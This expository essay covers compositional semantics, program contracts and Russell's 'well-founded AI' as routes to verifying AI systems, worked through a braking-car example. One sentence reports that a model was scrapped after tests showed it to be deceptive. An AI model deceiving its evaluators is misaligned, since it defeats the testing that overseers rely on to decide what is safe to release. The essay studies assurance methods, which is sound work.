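# What compositional semantics of AI components buys for verification and assurance

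## The claim that safe AI needs components with understood meaning

Compositional semantics gives meaning to programs and other formal expressions in such a way that the meaning of the whole depends only on the meanings of its components and how they fit together. In arithmetic, for example, anyone who knows what 3, 4 and the plus sign mean can work out 3 + 4, and can replace the 4 with 2 + 2 knowing that the result will not change. Computer scientists have long reasoned about software this way, and some AI researchers want to build AI that they can reason about in the same way. They hold that nobody can have justified confidence in a powerful AI system unless it is made from components its builders understand mathematically, so that they can derive the system's properties from those of its components.

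The best-known advocate of building AI from components with understood meaning is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. He calls the approach "well-founded AI". Today's leading systems are not built this way. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are trained by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and no engineer decides what any one of those numbers means.

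### A car that brakes by itself

We can introduce the vocabulary with a much smaller system, automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when something blocks the road and the driver does not react. Suppose it has three components. Perception takes in camera images and radar echoes and outputs an estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle and how fast the gap is closing. The controller takes in that estimate and the car's speed, and decides whether to brake. The brakes take in the controller's command and slow the car.

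A component is a piece of a system with stated inputs and outputs. It may itself consist of components, as the brakes consist of a pump, valves and discs. Perception is a learned component, a neural network that engineers fitted to a large collection of road pictures. Nobody wrote a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. But an engineer wrote the controller by hand, perhaps in a page of code, and can say what it will do for any input and why.

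A specification states precisely what a component or a system must do. The specification for the whole car might require it to stop before reaching a stationary obstacle that appears in its lane. The controller might be required to command full braking as soon as the reported gap shrinks to the car's stopping distance, and the perception component to report every obstacle, with a distance close to the true one. The perception specification is less exact than the other two because it is hard to write down, in terms of pixels, what makes a child in the road an obstacle and a drifting plastic bag not one.

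Verification means showing, by proof or by testing with a stated confidence, that something meets its specification. An engineer can prove that the controller meets its specification, but must measure the brakes on a test track. For perception, engineers usually run the network on many pictures that were not in its training data and report how often it errs.

Assurance is wider than verification, because it means justified confidence that the system is acceptable in its real use. A car could always meet the specification above and still be unacceptable. For example, it might also brake hard for shadows on the motorway, which the specification doesn't forbid, and be hit by the lorry behind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda with Russell on its planning committee, distinguishes verification ("did I build the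 system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). On its definition, assurance needs a good answer to both questions.

### What Russell has proposed

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, lists four lines of research on AI that is safe by design. One develops systems that learn what people want. Another develops "formal oracles", which can only take provably sound reasoning steps. A third extends existing methods for proving software correct. The fourth is well-founded AI, defined as systems that build on "a rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate" and allow the "derivation of overall agent properties from well-defined components and composition structures".

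In that definition, the substrate is the language in which the system holds its knowledge. It is semantic and decomposable if every expression in it has a definite meaning that a reader can work out piece by piece. The composition structure specifies which components feed into which others. "Derivation" is the ambitious requirement, because engineers would have to work out from the design that the agent has some property, as they work out the load a bridge will bear, rather than learn it by watching the agent for a long time.

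The slides for Russell's cybersecurity talk, *Safe AI*, give a small example of such a substrate, a program for spotting people who run many fake accounts. One line sets the probability that a person is honest. Another gives an honest person exactly one login and a dishonest person many. A third sets a probability of 0.99 that one login recommends another when they have the same owner and do business together. Every line is a claim about the world that a person can read, dispute and change, and together the lines determine how probable any pattern of logins and recommendations is. Such models are written in probabilistic programming languages, the substrate on which Russell has worked most. The slides also add two conditions that the Senate definition leaves out: verified software underneath the AI, and a secure digital ecosystem around it, in which hardware will not run software that lacks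 a certificate of safety.

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) contrasted this ideal with current practice. He wrote that for most of its history, AI proceeded by "component-based, mathematically rigorous design". Researchers split intelligence into parts, worked out each part mathematically, combined them, and could usually predict whether a change would improve the result. Deep learning replaced this with end-to-end training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts all the parameters of one large network together, in quintillions of small steps, to improve its performance on a vast body of data. The resulting network is a black box because nobody can explain its parameters, even though anyone with access can inspect them. Russell concluded that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as the makers of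 aircraft and medicines do.

The history somewhat flatters older AI, since many systems had components without much rigour. In an earlier essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) mentions that some rule-based expert systems of the 1980s handled uncertainty with ad hoc calculi.

Learned components can also have understood meanings, so the contrast is not between hand-written and learned systems. The July testimony describes AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a traditional game-playing system that searches through possible future moves, with two learned components, one to choose which branches to explore and one to judge positions. The 2022 essay goes further and holds that people can learn well-defined, modular representations from data, citing the whole of science as an example. By contrast, the December statement notes that many laboratories are building agents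 with language models as components. Such an agent has components in the full sense, with inputs and outputs, but its main component lacks a meaning from which anything about the agent would follow.

Russell reported that an average human player, using an unusual but legal style, can defeat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. The program, KataGo, has the same design as AlphaGo, a search with learned components, so being built from components did not protect it. *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024) records Russell's explanation that the programs fail to recognise certain groups of connected stones. A person can define a group in one English sentence or two lines of Python, and the definition holds for a board of any size. A network has to represent that definition as a circuit, which would need to be enormous and different for each board size, and it seems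 to learn a patchwork approximation instead. If this explanation is right, a learned component can agree with its intended meaning on almost everything its builders try and still not have that meaning.

In the same interview, Russell guessed that the technology behind language models would plateau. Models have improved a great deal since, so the guess now looks wrong. The case for well-founded AI does not depend on it, because people may still have no good reason to be confident about what a very capable system will do next.

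Russell (2024) sharpened the claim in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers. He objected to the phrase "making AI safe", as if the systems had arrived in an alien spaceship and engineers had to tame them. He proposed making safe AI instead, from elements that engineers understand and compose in ways they understand, so that they can analyse the whole as they analyse a nuclear power plant or an airplane. Russell said that systems built properly in this way would not need any testing. The airplane comparison doesn't support that, since aircraft makers do both calculations and flight tests. By October 2026 his emphasis had moved to testing and certification. OpenAI had just scrapped a model after tests showed it to be deceptive, and Russell commented in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, "I think it's about time". According to a Ukrainian account of the interview,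 InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell called perfect alignment with human goals unattainable and asked for compulsory state certification of models before release, as with passenger aircraft, which nobody may operate without lengthy trials and a certificate.

A regulator could not demand well-founded AI today, because nobody can yet supply it for a general-purpose system. Russell conceded in the July testimony that the technical understanding for a mandatory safe template is missing. In the interview with Bello, Russell compared probabilistic programming to a Ferrari in first gear, since engineers still have to provide the structure of the programs because no one knows how to make a machine learn it from scratch. A philanthropic grant from Schmidt Sciences supports work on the problem. The funder's profile, *Stuart Russell*, describes an "alternative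 bet" to deep learning that combines probabilistic programming, a theory of component-based agent design, and formal verification. None of the five papers listed there derives the safety of an agent from its components, though one improves inference in probabilistic programs and another generates programs with a neural network. Song and colleagues also list building systems from smaller verified components as a research direction, but they state that current methods of formal and quantitative verification cannot give strong assurance about frontier systems.

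### The argument in six premises

These short statements leave much of the reasoning unstated. The full argument needs six premises to conclude that AI that people can trust with high stakes must consist of components with understood meaning.

1. *Each component has a meaning that people and tools can reason with.* The car's controller passes easily and its perception network is the hard case. The premise fails if the system cannot do without some component that has no description simpler than its own parameters.

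2. *The property wanted of the whole follows from properties of the components and their arrangement.* Stopping in time should follow from a good distance estimate, a prompt command and strong enough brakes. The premise fails if every component can meet its specification while the whole still lacks the property. The question is open enough that a new research institute, RESI, has made it part of its programme to study whether guarantees survive when engineers combine systems with tools, people and institutions.

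3. *Deriving the property costs less than analysing the whole, and the result is strong enough to be useful.* Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a case where the saving is large. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million, and engineers can establish the first figure with far fewer trials than the second would take. The premise fails if specifying and checking the components costs more than examining the finished system, or if the guarantee that comes out is too weak for anyone to act on.

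4. *Each component meets its specification in the conditions the whole creates, also after further learning.* When a car brakes hard its nose dips and the camera tilts towards the road, so the controller's decisions alter what perception receives. *Further learning* covers the case where the manufacturer retrains the network on new pictures. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a formally analysable model of their surroundings as they learn, so that verification can keep pace, but presents this as a vision for the next generation of agents. The premise fails if the other components, or a round of retraining, push a component outside the range in which anyone verified it.

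5. *The specifications are true of the machine in the world.* A proof about brakes on dry tarmac is no help on ice. The premise fails if the formal description differs from the actual car and road in a way that affects safety.

6. *Systems trained end to end cannot offer the same.* The premise fails if someone obtains equally strong assurance for a black box, whether by testing it, by finding out how it works inside, or by putting a verified check around it.

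Premises 1 to 5 would show that composition is one way to get assurance. Premise 6 makes it the only way, and Russell has stated that premise at different strengths. In the slides, he described black-box AI as "unlikely" to support the assurance that society requires. In the 2024 talk, he said it is impossible to make high-confidence statements about the technology the companies have chosen.

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, take a more relaxed view than either. They call for a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model. They are explicitly agnostic about how developers produced the AI, which may remain uninterpretable as long as the proof succeeds. On that plan, the perception network could stay a black box if engineers could prove enough about what the car does with its outputs.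 The demand for understood meaning would then apply to the world model, which people have to be able to trust and which, they add, should ideally be interpretable. So premise 6 could be false of the AI while something close to it remained true of the model that the proof depends on.

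## What it means for a component to have an understood meaning

The first premise requires each component to have a meaning that people and tools can reason with. Computer scientists have had a precise account of such meanings since about 1970, when Dana Scott and Christopher Strachey worked out denotational semantics at Oxford. It assigns a mathematical object, the denotation, to every piece of a program, independently of the machine that runs it.

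Scott and Strachey's *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* (1971) begins with binary numerals. The numeral 101 is a string of marks that denotes the number five. For numerals longer than one digit, writing a 0 after a numeral doubles its number, and writing a 1 doubles it and adds one. Since 1 denotes one, 10 denotes two and 101 denotes five. The schoolbook method of adding numerals digit by digit is correct if the numeral it produces always denotes the sum of the two original numbers. We can't state that condition, let alone prove that it holds, without first saying which number each numeral denotes, even if that seems too obvious to state.

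### Programs as functions

A command in a program denotes a function from states to states, where a state is the list of current values of the variables. Suppose there are two variables, s and v, both whole numbers. The assignment `s := s + v` denotes the function that takes (s, v) to (s + v, v), and `v := v − 1` denotes the function that takes (s, v) to (s, v − 1). Two commands in sequence denote the composition of their functions, so `s := s + v; v := v − 1` takes (s, v) to (s + v, v − 1). In the opposite order, the commands take (s, v) to (s + v − 1, v − 1).

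Loops are harder. The controller of the braking car might use these two commands to work out how much room it needs. Let v be the closing speed that perception reports, in whole metres per second, and suppose the brakes take one metre per second off it every second. The gap then shrinks by about v metres in the first second, v − 1 in the next, and so on. This loop adds them up:

`while v ≠ 0 do (s := s + v; v := v − 1)`

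From s = 0 and v = 3 it ends with s = 6 and v = 0. To find the function f that the loop denotes for all starting states, note that running the loop means stopping if v is 0, and otherwise running the body once and then the whole loop again. So f must satisfy:

f(s, v) = (s, v) if v = 0, and f(s + v, v − 1) otherwise.

Since f appears on both sides, we have to solve this equation for f, and it has too many solutions. If v starts out negative, subtracting 1 never brings it to 0 and the loop runs forever. For those states, the equation only requires f to give the same answer before and after each pass, so a function that sends every state with negative v to (99, 0) satisfies it. The lecture slides *Denotational Semantics* show that every constant function solves the equation for a loop that adds 1 to x forever. The equations for some other recursive commands have too few solutions. If p means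 "do p, then add 1 to x", the final x would have to equal itself plus one.

Scott and Strachey's way out is to let a function have no value in some states, and to choose the least solution, the one that has values only where the equation forces them. For the braking loop it can be built up in steps. Start with f₀, which has no value anywhere. Putting f₀ into the right-hand side of the equation gives f₁, which has a value only when v = 0, where it leaves the state alone. Putting f₁ in gives f₂, which also covers v = 1 and takes (s, 1) to (s + 1, 0). Then f₃ takes (s, 2) to (s + 3, 0). Each function in the series covers the runs that finish within one more pass, and the denotation of the loop is all of them together:

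f(s, v) = (s + v(v + 1)/2, 0) for v ≥ 0, and no value for v < 0.

The meaning of a loop or recursive command is the least fixed point of the step that turns each function into the next. A further step leaves it unchanged, and every other solution contains it. Scott and Strachey represent "no value" as an extra value, ⊥ (read "bottom"), and use a theorem about ordered sets to show that every loop and recursive command in their language has a least solution.

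Compositionality lets the engineer use this one line of algebra, which describes infinitely many runs, without thinking about the loop again. A semantics is compositional if, for each way of joining components, some operation on their denotations yields the denotation of the whole. Pagin and Westerståhl show in *Compositionality* that, provided every part of a meaningful expression also has a meaning, this is equivalent to saying that exchanging a component for another with the same denotation never changes the denotation of the whole. So an engineer who wants to swap a component only has to compare two functions, and need not re-examine the rest of the program.

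The comparison has to be exact, however. The formula `s := s + v × (v + 1) / 2; v := 0` gives the same result as the loop in one step when v is 0 or more. When v is −2, because the car in front is pulling away, the loop runs forever and the formula returns one metre, which is also wrong. The two have different denotations, so replacing the loop with the formula is safe only if something guarantees that v is never negative. Engineers write such conditions into contracts.

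Even where the two functions agree, they don't record running time, because they only map states to states. The loop needs v passes and the formula needs one, so the swap could matter a great deal if the controller has to answer within ten milliseconds. Adding the elapsed time to the state as a third variable fixes this, because the two programs then no longer share a denotation.

### Matching the denotation to the running program

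Adequacy ties a program's denotation to what a machine does. A semantics is adequate if running a program produces a result exactly when the denotation gives that result, and the program runs forever exactly when the denotation is ⊥. In the 1970s Gordon Plotkin proved adequacy for PCF, a tiny language of functions on numbers and truth values that theorists use as a test case. If components A and B have the same denotation, then by compositionality, replacing A with B in a program doesn't change the program's denotation. By adequacy, it therefore doesn't change the result of running the program.

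Adequacy can fail in small ways that are easy to miss. In ordinary arithmetic the order of addition makes no difference, but in standard computer arithmetic 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 add up to either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two are added first. If a semantics treats a program's numbers as real numbers, a proof that two formulas are equal does not guarantee that programs computing them will print the same result.

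A semantics is fully abstract if two components have the same denotation exactly when they behave the same in every surrounding program. This is stronger than the guarantee just derived, which is only that components with the same denotation behave the same. The converse fails for the standard semantics of PCF, and Plotkin's example of the failure involves a function called "parallel or".

Picture two obstacle detectors, each of which may answer true, answer false or hang. A program that does one thing at a time has to ask one of them first, and if that one hangs, the program hangs too, even if the other would have answered true. Parallel or consults both at once and answers true as soon as either does:

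| First detector | Second detector | Parallel or |
| --- | --- | --- |
| true | ⊥ | true |
| ⊥ | true | true |
| false | false | false |
| false | ⊥ | ⊥ |

PCF programs do one thing at a time, so none of them can compute parallel or, but the standard semantics still includes it among the possible inputs to a program. Suppose two programs, T₁ and T₂, each take a function and test it against the first three rows of the table. If the function passes, T₁ returns true and T₂ returns false. Otherwise, both run forever. Only parallel or passes, so T₁ and T₂ run forever on every function written in PCF, and no PCF program can tell them apart. Their denotations still differ, because they give different answers for parallel or. Plotkin showed that adding parallel or to the language removes this mismatch. Without that addition, theorists did not find satisfactory fully abstract models until the 1990s.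 Those models treat a program as a strategy in a game against its surroundings.

For assurance, losing adequacy is much worse than losing full abstraction, because without adequacy a proof about the denotation is no proof about the program. If only full abstraction is lost, the proofs are still good, but some true conclusions can't be proved. For example, an engineer comparing denotations would refuse to swap T₁ for T₂, though the swap is harmless. The loss also affects statements other than equations, which Longley and Plotkin studied in *Logical Full Abstraction and PCF*. "T₁ never answers, whatever function it receives" is true when the functions are PCF programs but false in the standard model, so it can't be proved there. Longley and Plotkin's main result is that a standard model gets such logical statements right exactly when it is fully abstract and every object in it is the denotation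 of some program.

The example also shows that whether two components are interchangeable depends on which surroundings are possible. A car can run its two detectors on separate processors, which makes parallel-or easy to build. Two components that behave the same in every sequential program may then behave differently in that car.

### Components that are sometimes wrong

The account doesn't yet cover perception, because the same kind of road sometimes produces a correct report and sometimes a wrong one. A probabilistic component denotes a map from inputs to probability distributions over outputs. In 1981, Dexter Kozen gave this kind of semantics to a small programming language with random choices. Russell's program for spotting fake accounts has a meaning in much the same sense.

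To compose two such components, one sums over the value that passes between them. Write K(y | x) for the probability that the first component outputs y when it receives x, and L(z | y) for the probability that the second outputs z when it receives y. The pair together then outputs z with probability

Σ L(z | y) × K(y | x), summed over every possible y.

If y can take a continuous range of values, as a distance can, an integral replaces the sum.

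Suppose the road is either blocked or clear, and perception reports one or the other. On a blocked road it reports "blocked" with probability 0.98, and on a clear road with probability 0.05. The controller and brakes together stop the car with probability 0.99 after a report of "blocked" and, through some fault, with probability 0.01 after a report of "clear". On a blocked road the car then brakes with probability

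0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.9704,

and on a clear road with probability

0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.059.

The 0.02 × 0.01 in the first line is the probability that perception misses the obstacle and the brakes come on anyway, by luck. Replacing this perception component with any other that has the same probabilities would not change either result.

As before, the meaning of a loop is a least fixed point. Suppose the perception component keeps taking pictures until it is confident enough to report, and each picture has an independent 0.9 chance of being good enough. The successive approximations give a probability of 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999 that it has reported, and the least fixed point gives 1. If mud covers the lens so that no picture is good enough, the approximations and the fixed point all give 0. When the probabilities of all possible reports add up to less than 1, the remainder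 is the probability that the component never answers.

The sum is correct only if the road affects the brakes solely through the report. Heavy rain can spoil both the camera's view and the tyres' grip, and then rain has to be part of the input to both components. A trained network usually gives the same report whenever it gets the same picture, so the chance expressed by the figure of 0.98 comes from the variety of pictures that blocked roads produce. The figure therefore describes the network together with those roads. It could be quite different in a snowier country even if the network were unchanged, and an engineer cannot work out from any semantics which figure is true of the actual roads.

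### Compositional meanings are cheap

*From compositional to systematic semantics* (Zadrozny, 1994) proves that any assignment of meanings to expressions, however irregular, can be recast as a compositional one from which the original meanings can be recovered. Each expression's new meaning is a huge table. The table for "high" contains the old meaning of "high" and an entry for each expression that can follow it. The entry for "wall" is a high wall, and the entry for "seas" is the open sea. Looking up "seas" in this table gives the meaning of "high seas", so the meaning of the whole is a function of the meanings of the parts, as compositionality requires, even though "high seas" is an idiom.

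The same trick works for the car if we define the meaning of the perception network as a table of what the entire car does with each controller that engineers might connect to the network. Engineers can then "derive" the car's behaviour from its components by looking up an answer that somebody found earlier by examining the whole car. Requiring the table to be computable does not rule this out, because Zadrozny shows that a computer can produce such a table whenever the original meanings are computable.

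In reply, Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, gives an even simpler construction. Each expression's new meaning is a pair containing the expression itself and its old meaning. The semantics is then trivially compositional, because no two expressions share a meaning and so there are no synonyms whose exchange could change the meaning of a larger expression. Westerståhl concludes that such theorems reveal nothing of interest. Compositionality really fails when two expressions have the same meaning but swapping them changes the meaning of a larger expression, and both constructions remove the failure by giving the two expressions different meanings. In programming, a loop and an exact equivalent would then differ in meaning because they are spelled differently, so an engineer could no longer rely on sameness of meaning to replace one component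 with another.

Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answer that the critics have added a requirement to the definition of compositionality: expressions that are synonymous under the old semantics must stay synonymous under the new one. No compositional semantics can meet that requirement if two such expressions behave differently inside a third. They also offer a version of the theorem in which expressions that are interchangeable everywhere share a meaning. Pagin and Westerståhl hold that a new semantics is of interest only if it agrees with the old one in some suitable sense, and they know of no theorem showing that such a semantics always exists. Kracht objects that the triviality proofs rest on a notion of compositionality that does not match our intuitions.

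Compositionality can fail if the meanings are fixed in advance, but it can always be achieved if we are free to choose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) therefore treats it as a real constraint only in combination with further assumptions about syntax and meaning. This matters for AI because computer scientists are free to choose the meanings, so they can always claim to have a compositional semantics. Westerståhl observes in *Questions about Compositionality* that they regard compositionality as a desirable design principle, while philosophers argue about whether it is true of the languages people speak.

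Full abstraction, which Zadrozny, on a referee's suggestion, mentions as a further constraint, can also be satisfied trivially. We can define a component's meaning as the set of all components that could replace it in any surrounding program without an observable difference. This semantics is compositional, adequate and fully abstract by construction. But checking whether two components have the same meaning would require considering every surrounding program, which is the work a semantics is supposed to spare us.

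Zadrozny's remedy is to require that the operations on meanings come from a limited class, such as polynomials. His example is decimal numerals. If a numeral grows by adding digits on the right, then appending 5 to 34 gives 10 × 34 + 5, and the same polynomial works every time. If it grows on the left, then putting 3 in front of 45 gives 3 × 100 + 45, while putting 3 in front of 5 gives 3 × 10 + 5. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two numbers covers all such cases. In fact, no function of the two numbers does, because his grammar allows leading zeros. The numerals 5 and 05 denote the same number, but putting 3 in front of them gives 35 and 305, which are different numbers.

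We can repair this by letting each numeral denote a pair, its number and its length. Putting 3 in front of 45, which denotes (45, 2), then gives (3 × 10² + 45, 3), and the rule works for every numeral, with or without leading zeros. This repair adds one relevant fact to the meaning, much as the elapsed time did for the braking loop, whereas Zadrozny's table adds all the answers. Pagin and Westerståhl describe a related but stronger form of compositionality, in which the operations on meanings must be easy to compute from a finite set of elementary operations.

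### The exact denotation of a neural network

A neural network already has a compositional semantics. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds some constants and applies a simple function to each result, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer denotes the function from its inputs to its outputs, and the network denotes the composition of these functions. Apart from rounding, this semantics is adequate, and anyone may replace a layer with another that computes the same function. If premise 1 required nothing more, today's language models would already satisfy it, even though nobody calls their layers understood.

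A network with several layers can still have an understood meaning. For example, suppose a tiny network receives two estimates of the distance to an obstacle, x from the camera and y from the radar. Its first layer computes max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), and its second layer adds the two. The result is |x − y|, the amount by which the camera and the radar disagree. A reader who has seen that formula fully understands the network. Nobody has such a formula for the car's perception network, and the only known way to write down its denotation is to list the weights.

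Longley and Plotkin describe denotational semantics as giving denotations in terms of "previously understood mathematical structures". Functions from long lists of numbers to short ones are well understood as a class, but specifying one with millions of weights does not make that particular function understood.

The specification requires perception to report every obstacle. The denotation of the seventh layer is about the numbers it receives from the sixth, and nobody knows how to express "a child is in the road" in terms of those numbers. The denotation of the whole network has the same problem, since its inputs are pixels. Interpretability researchers are looking inside trained networks for descriptions in more useful terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open question whether language models encode anything like a compositional semantics for the sentences they process,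 because their vectors are so long and their computations so complex that the elements are difficult to separate. Whether the layers compose is a different question, and they do so by construction.

The network's denotation is also too detailed. The braking loop's denotation leaves out the number of passes, which doesn't affect the distance, but the perception network's denotation includes its response to every possible change in every pixel, even a slight change in the colour of the sky. If engineers train the same network twice from different random starting weights, the results will almost certainly have different denotations, though both may detect pedestrians equally well. The rule that components with the same denotation can replace each other then permits hardly any replacements, as with Westerståhl's pairs.

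People cannot deduce much from it either. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero either passes its number on or blocks it. For any one pattern of passing and blocking, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But 300 such units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰, and a network that processes camera images has far more than 300 units. Checking the patterns one by one is therefore infeasible, though software can often rule out many at once, so it may still be possible to analyse small networks.

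### What "understood" has to add

Premise 1 therefore requires a denotation to meet three conditions besides being compositional. People must be able to state the property they want in its vocabulary. It must leave out detail that makes no difference to that property, so that different components can have the same denotation. And people or their tools must be able to carry out the deduction in the time they have. The formula for the braking loop meets these conditions if the property concerns distance, because it is in metres, it leaves out the passes, and checking it takes school algebra. Russell's two-line definition of a group of stones in Go meets them for a board of any size. Zadrozny's table does not meet them, because filling it in requires analysing every whole system first.

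On this account, a component can be understood with respect to one property and not another. The formula for the loop is useless for proving that the controller answers in time. An engineer can also understand one property of a black box. Suppose the last step of the perception network replaces a negative closing speed with zero and rounds the result to a whole number. Then a one-line proof shows that v is a non-negative whole number, whatever the millions of weights before that step are, and so the controller's loop always finishes. But nobody can prove from the same weights that the network will report a child in the road, so premise 1 fails for the property that the perception component is there to provide.

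## What a component assumes and what it guarantees

An engineer can safely replace the loop in the car's controller with the one-line formula only if the closing speed is never negative. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for facts about programs that depend on such a condition. The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true when program C starts, then Q is true when C finishes. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. The loop and the formula both satisfy

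{s = 0 and v = n, for a whole number n ≥ 0} C {s = n(n + 1)/2 and v = 0}

so anyone who relies only on this triple can use either program, without asking what it does with a speed of −2.

To prove the triple for the loop, we need an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after every pass. We can use s + v(v + 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2. It is true at the start, when s is 0 and v is n. Each pass adds v to s and subtracts v from v(v + 1)/2, so their sum stays the same. When the loop stops, v is 0 and the invariant reduces to s = n(n + 1)/2. Hoare's triples cover only runs that finish, so we must show separately that the loop stops. It does, because v starts as a non-negative whole number and falls by one on every pass.

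Triples can also be combined in sequence. If {P} C₁ {Q} and {Q} C₂ {R} hold, then so does {P} C₁; C₂ {R}. The first program's postcondition is the second's precondition, so users of the combined program don't need to know Q.

### Contracts for components that keep running

A precondition and a postcondition suit a program that takes an input, computes a result and stops. But the car's controller receives a new estimate several times a second for as long as the car is on, and it runs alongside perception and the brakes. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, adapted Hoare's idea to processes that run at the same time and send each other messages, giving each process a pair of assertions. Around the same time, Cliff Jones developed a similar method for programs that share variables, in which each program relies on the others to change those variables only in certain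 ways. Since the late 2000s, Albert Benveniste and others have developed a general theory of such pairs that also covers machinery and its physical surroundings.

In that theory a contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are both sets of traces. For the brakes, A could contain every trace in which the road is dry, and G every trace in which full braking slows the car by at least 8 metres per second each second. A component satisfies the contract if every trace it can produce is either outside A or inside G. Similarly, the datasheet for an electronic part lists the temperature and input voltage limits within which the manufacturer guarantees the part's output.

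When a contract's assumption is false, the component can do anything and still satisfy the contract. This makes it easy to write a contract that a component can satisfy but that guarantees nothing useful. For example, if the perception component's contract assumes that the road is always empty, a component that never reports anything will satisfy it. A proof that a component meets its contract is therefore only as useful as the evidence that the assumption will be true in use.

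One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when

A′ ⊆ A, and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′,

where ¬A is the set of traces outside A. The second condition compares the guarantees together with the traces in which each contract leaves the component free. Suppose the car's designers ask for distance estimates within 1 metre in dry weather, and a supplier offers 0.5 metres in any weather. The offer refines the request, so the designers can accept it without looking inside the component.

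Refinement is a partial order, and many pairs of contracts are not comparable. For example, one contract for brakes might guarantee a deceleration of 8 m/s² on dry roads, and another 5 m/s² on dry and wet roads. Neither refines the other, because the second assumes less but also guarantees less. Both are refined by a third contract, called their conjunction, which assumes that the road is dry or wet and guarantees 8 m/s² on dry roads and 5 m/s² on wet ones.

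Two training runs of the perception network almost never produce the same denotation. Both networks may still satisfy the same contract, because the contract limits the error in metres, not the response to every pixel.

### Joining two contracts

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, describe a software tool that calculates with contracts. They treat a component as the set of traces it allows, so two components together allow only the traces that both allow. If the first satisfies (A₁, G₁) and the second (A₂, G₂), then the pair satisfies the contract with

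assumption: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ ¬G₁) ∪ (A₂ ∩ ¬G₂)

guarantee: (G₁ ∪ ¬A₁) ∩ (G₂ ∪ ¬A₂)

The guarantee is that both contracts hold. The assumption has three terms. The first contains the traces in which both components' assumptions are true. The other two contain traces in which a component's assumption is true but its guarantee fails. Components that satisfy their contracts never produce such traces, so including them is harmless, and it allows one component to satisfy the other's assumption.

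For example, the controller's loop assumes that every closing speed it receives is a non-negative whole number, and the last step of the perception network guarantees exactly that, whatever the road looks like. A₁ therefore contains all traces, and A₂ equals G₁. The first two terms of the combined assumption become G₁ and ¬G₁, which together contain every trace, so the pair assumes nothing about the rest of the world, even though the controller alone does.

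The formula tends to produce longer contracts than the originals, and they include quantities that nobody outside the system can see, such as the estimate that passes from perception to the controller. Incer and colleagues deal with this by using a looser contract that includes only the inputs and outputs of the whole system. Any system that satisfies the exact contract also satisfies the looser one, so Pacti may return the looser one instead. It can do this for contracts made of linear inequalities.

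An operation called the quotient can also derive a contract for a component that nobody has built yet. It takes the contract for the whole car and the contracts for the existing components, and returns the loosest contract under which the new component would complete the system. Another operation, merging, combines contracts that cover different aspects of one component. For example, one contract for the controller could cover the distance at which it brakes, and another the ten milliseconds in which it has to respond. According to *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024), which applies Pacti to aerospace design, merging is common when several teams design the same system at once.

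Contracts are meant to let teams work separately. If the composition of the component contracts refines the contract for the whole system, each supplier can build to its own contract and the assembled system will meet the requirement. Premise 4 of the argument for composition requires each component to meet its specification under the conditions the whole system creates. Contracts turn that premise into a list of assumptions, and an engineer can look for the component that guarantees each one. Any assumption that no component guarantees is an assumption about the outside world.

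### When the car has to brake

The braking car shows what such a list looks like. The car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. These are the contracts:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | A clear view of the obstacle | An estimate every 0.1 s, within 1 m of the true distance |
| Controller | An estimate every 0.1 s | Full braking from the first estimate at or below a threshold T, until the car stands still |
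| Brakes | A dry road | Under full braking, a loss of at least 8 m/s of speed every second |
| Whole car | A clear view, a dry road, a speed of at most 20 m/s, and more than 25 m to the obstacle at the first estimate | The car stops before the obstacle |

To find the threshold T, we can start with the braking distance. A car with speed v and constant deceleration b needs v²/(2b) to stop, which is 400/16 = 25 m here. So braking has to begin while the true distance is more than 25 m.

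Now consider the last estimate before braking starts. It was above T, or the controller would already have braked. The estimate may be 1 m too high, so all we know about the true distance at that moment is that it was more than T − 1. The car then travels 2 m before the next estimate arrives. When the controller finally brakes, the true distance is therefore more than T − 3. This has to be at least 25, which gives

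T = 25 + 1 + 2 = 28 m.

The controller must start braking as soon as an estimate is 28 m or less. If the first estimate is already that low, the last line of the table covers the case, because the car then has more than 25 m left.

A lower threshold is unsafe. With T = 27.5, an estimate of 27.6 m could come from a true distance of 26.6 m. The controller would wait, and by the next estimate the car would have 24.6 m left but need 25 m.

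The first description of this controller had it brake as soon as the reported gap shrank to the stopping distance, which sets T at 25. In the worst case, the car then starts braking a little over 22 m from the obstacle and hits it at nearly 7 m/s (25 km/h), even though perception, controller and brakes all meet their specifications. The error shows up only when someone tries to derive the car's contract from the contracts of its components and fails.

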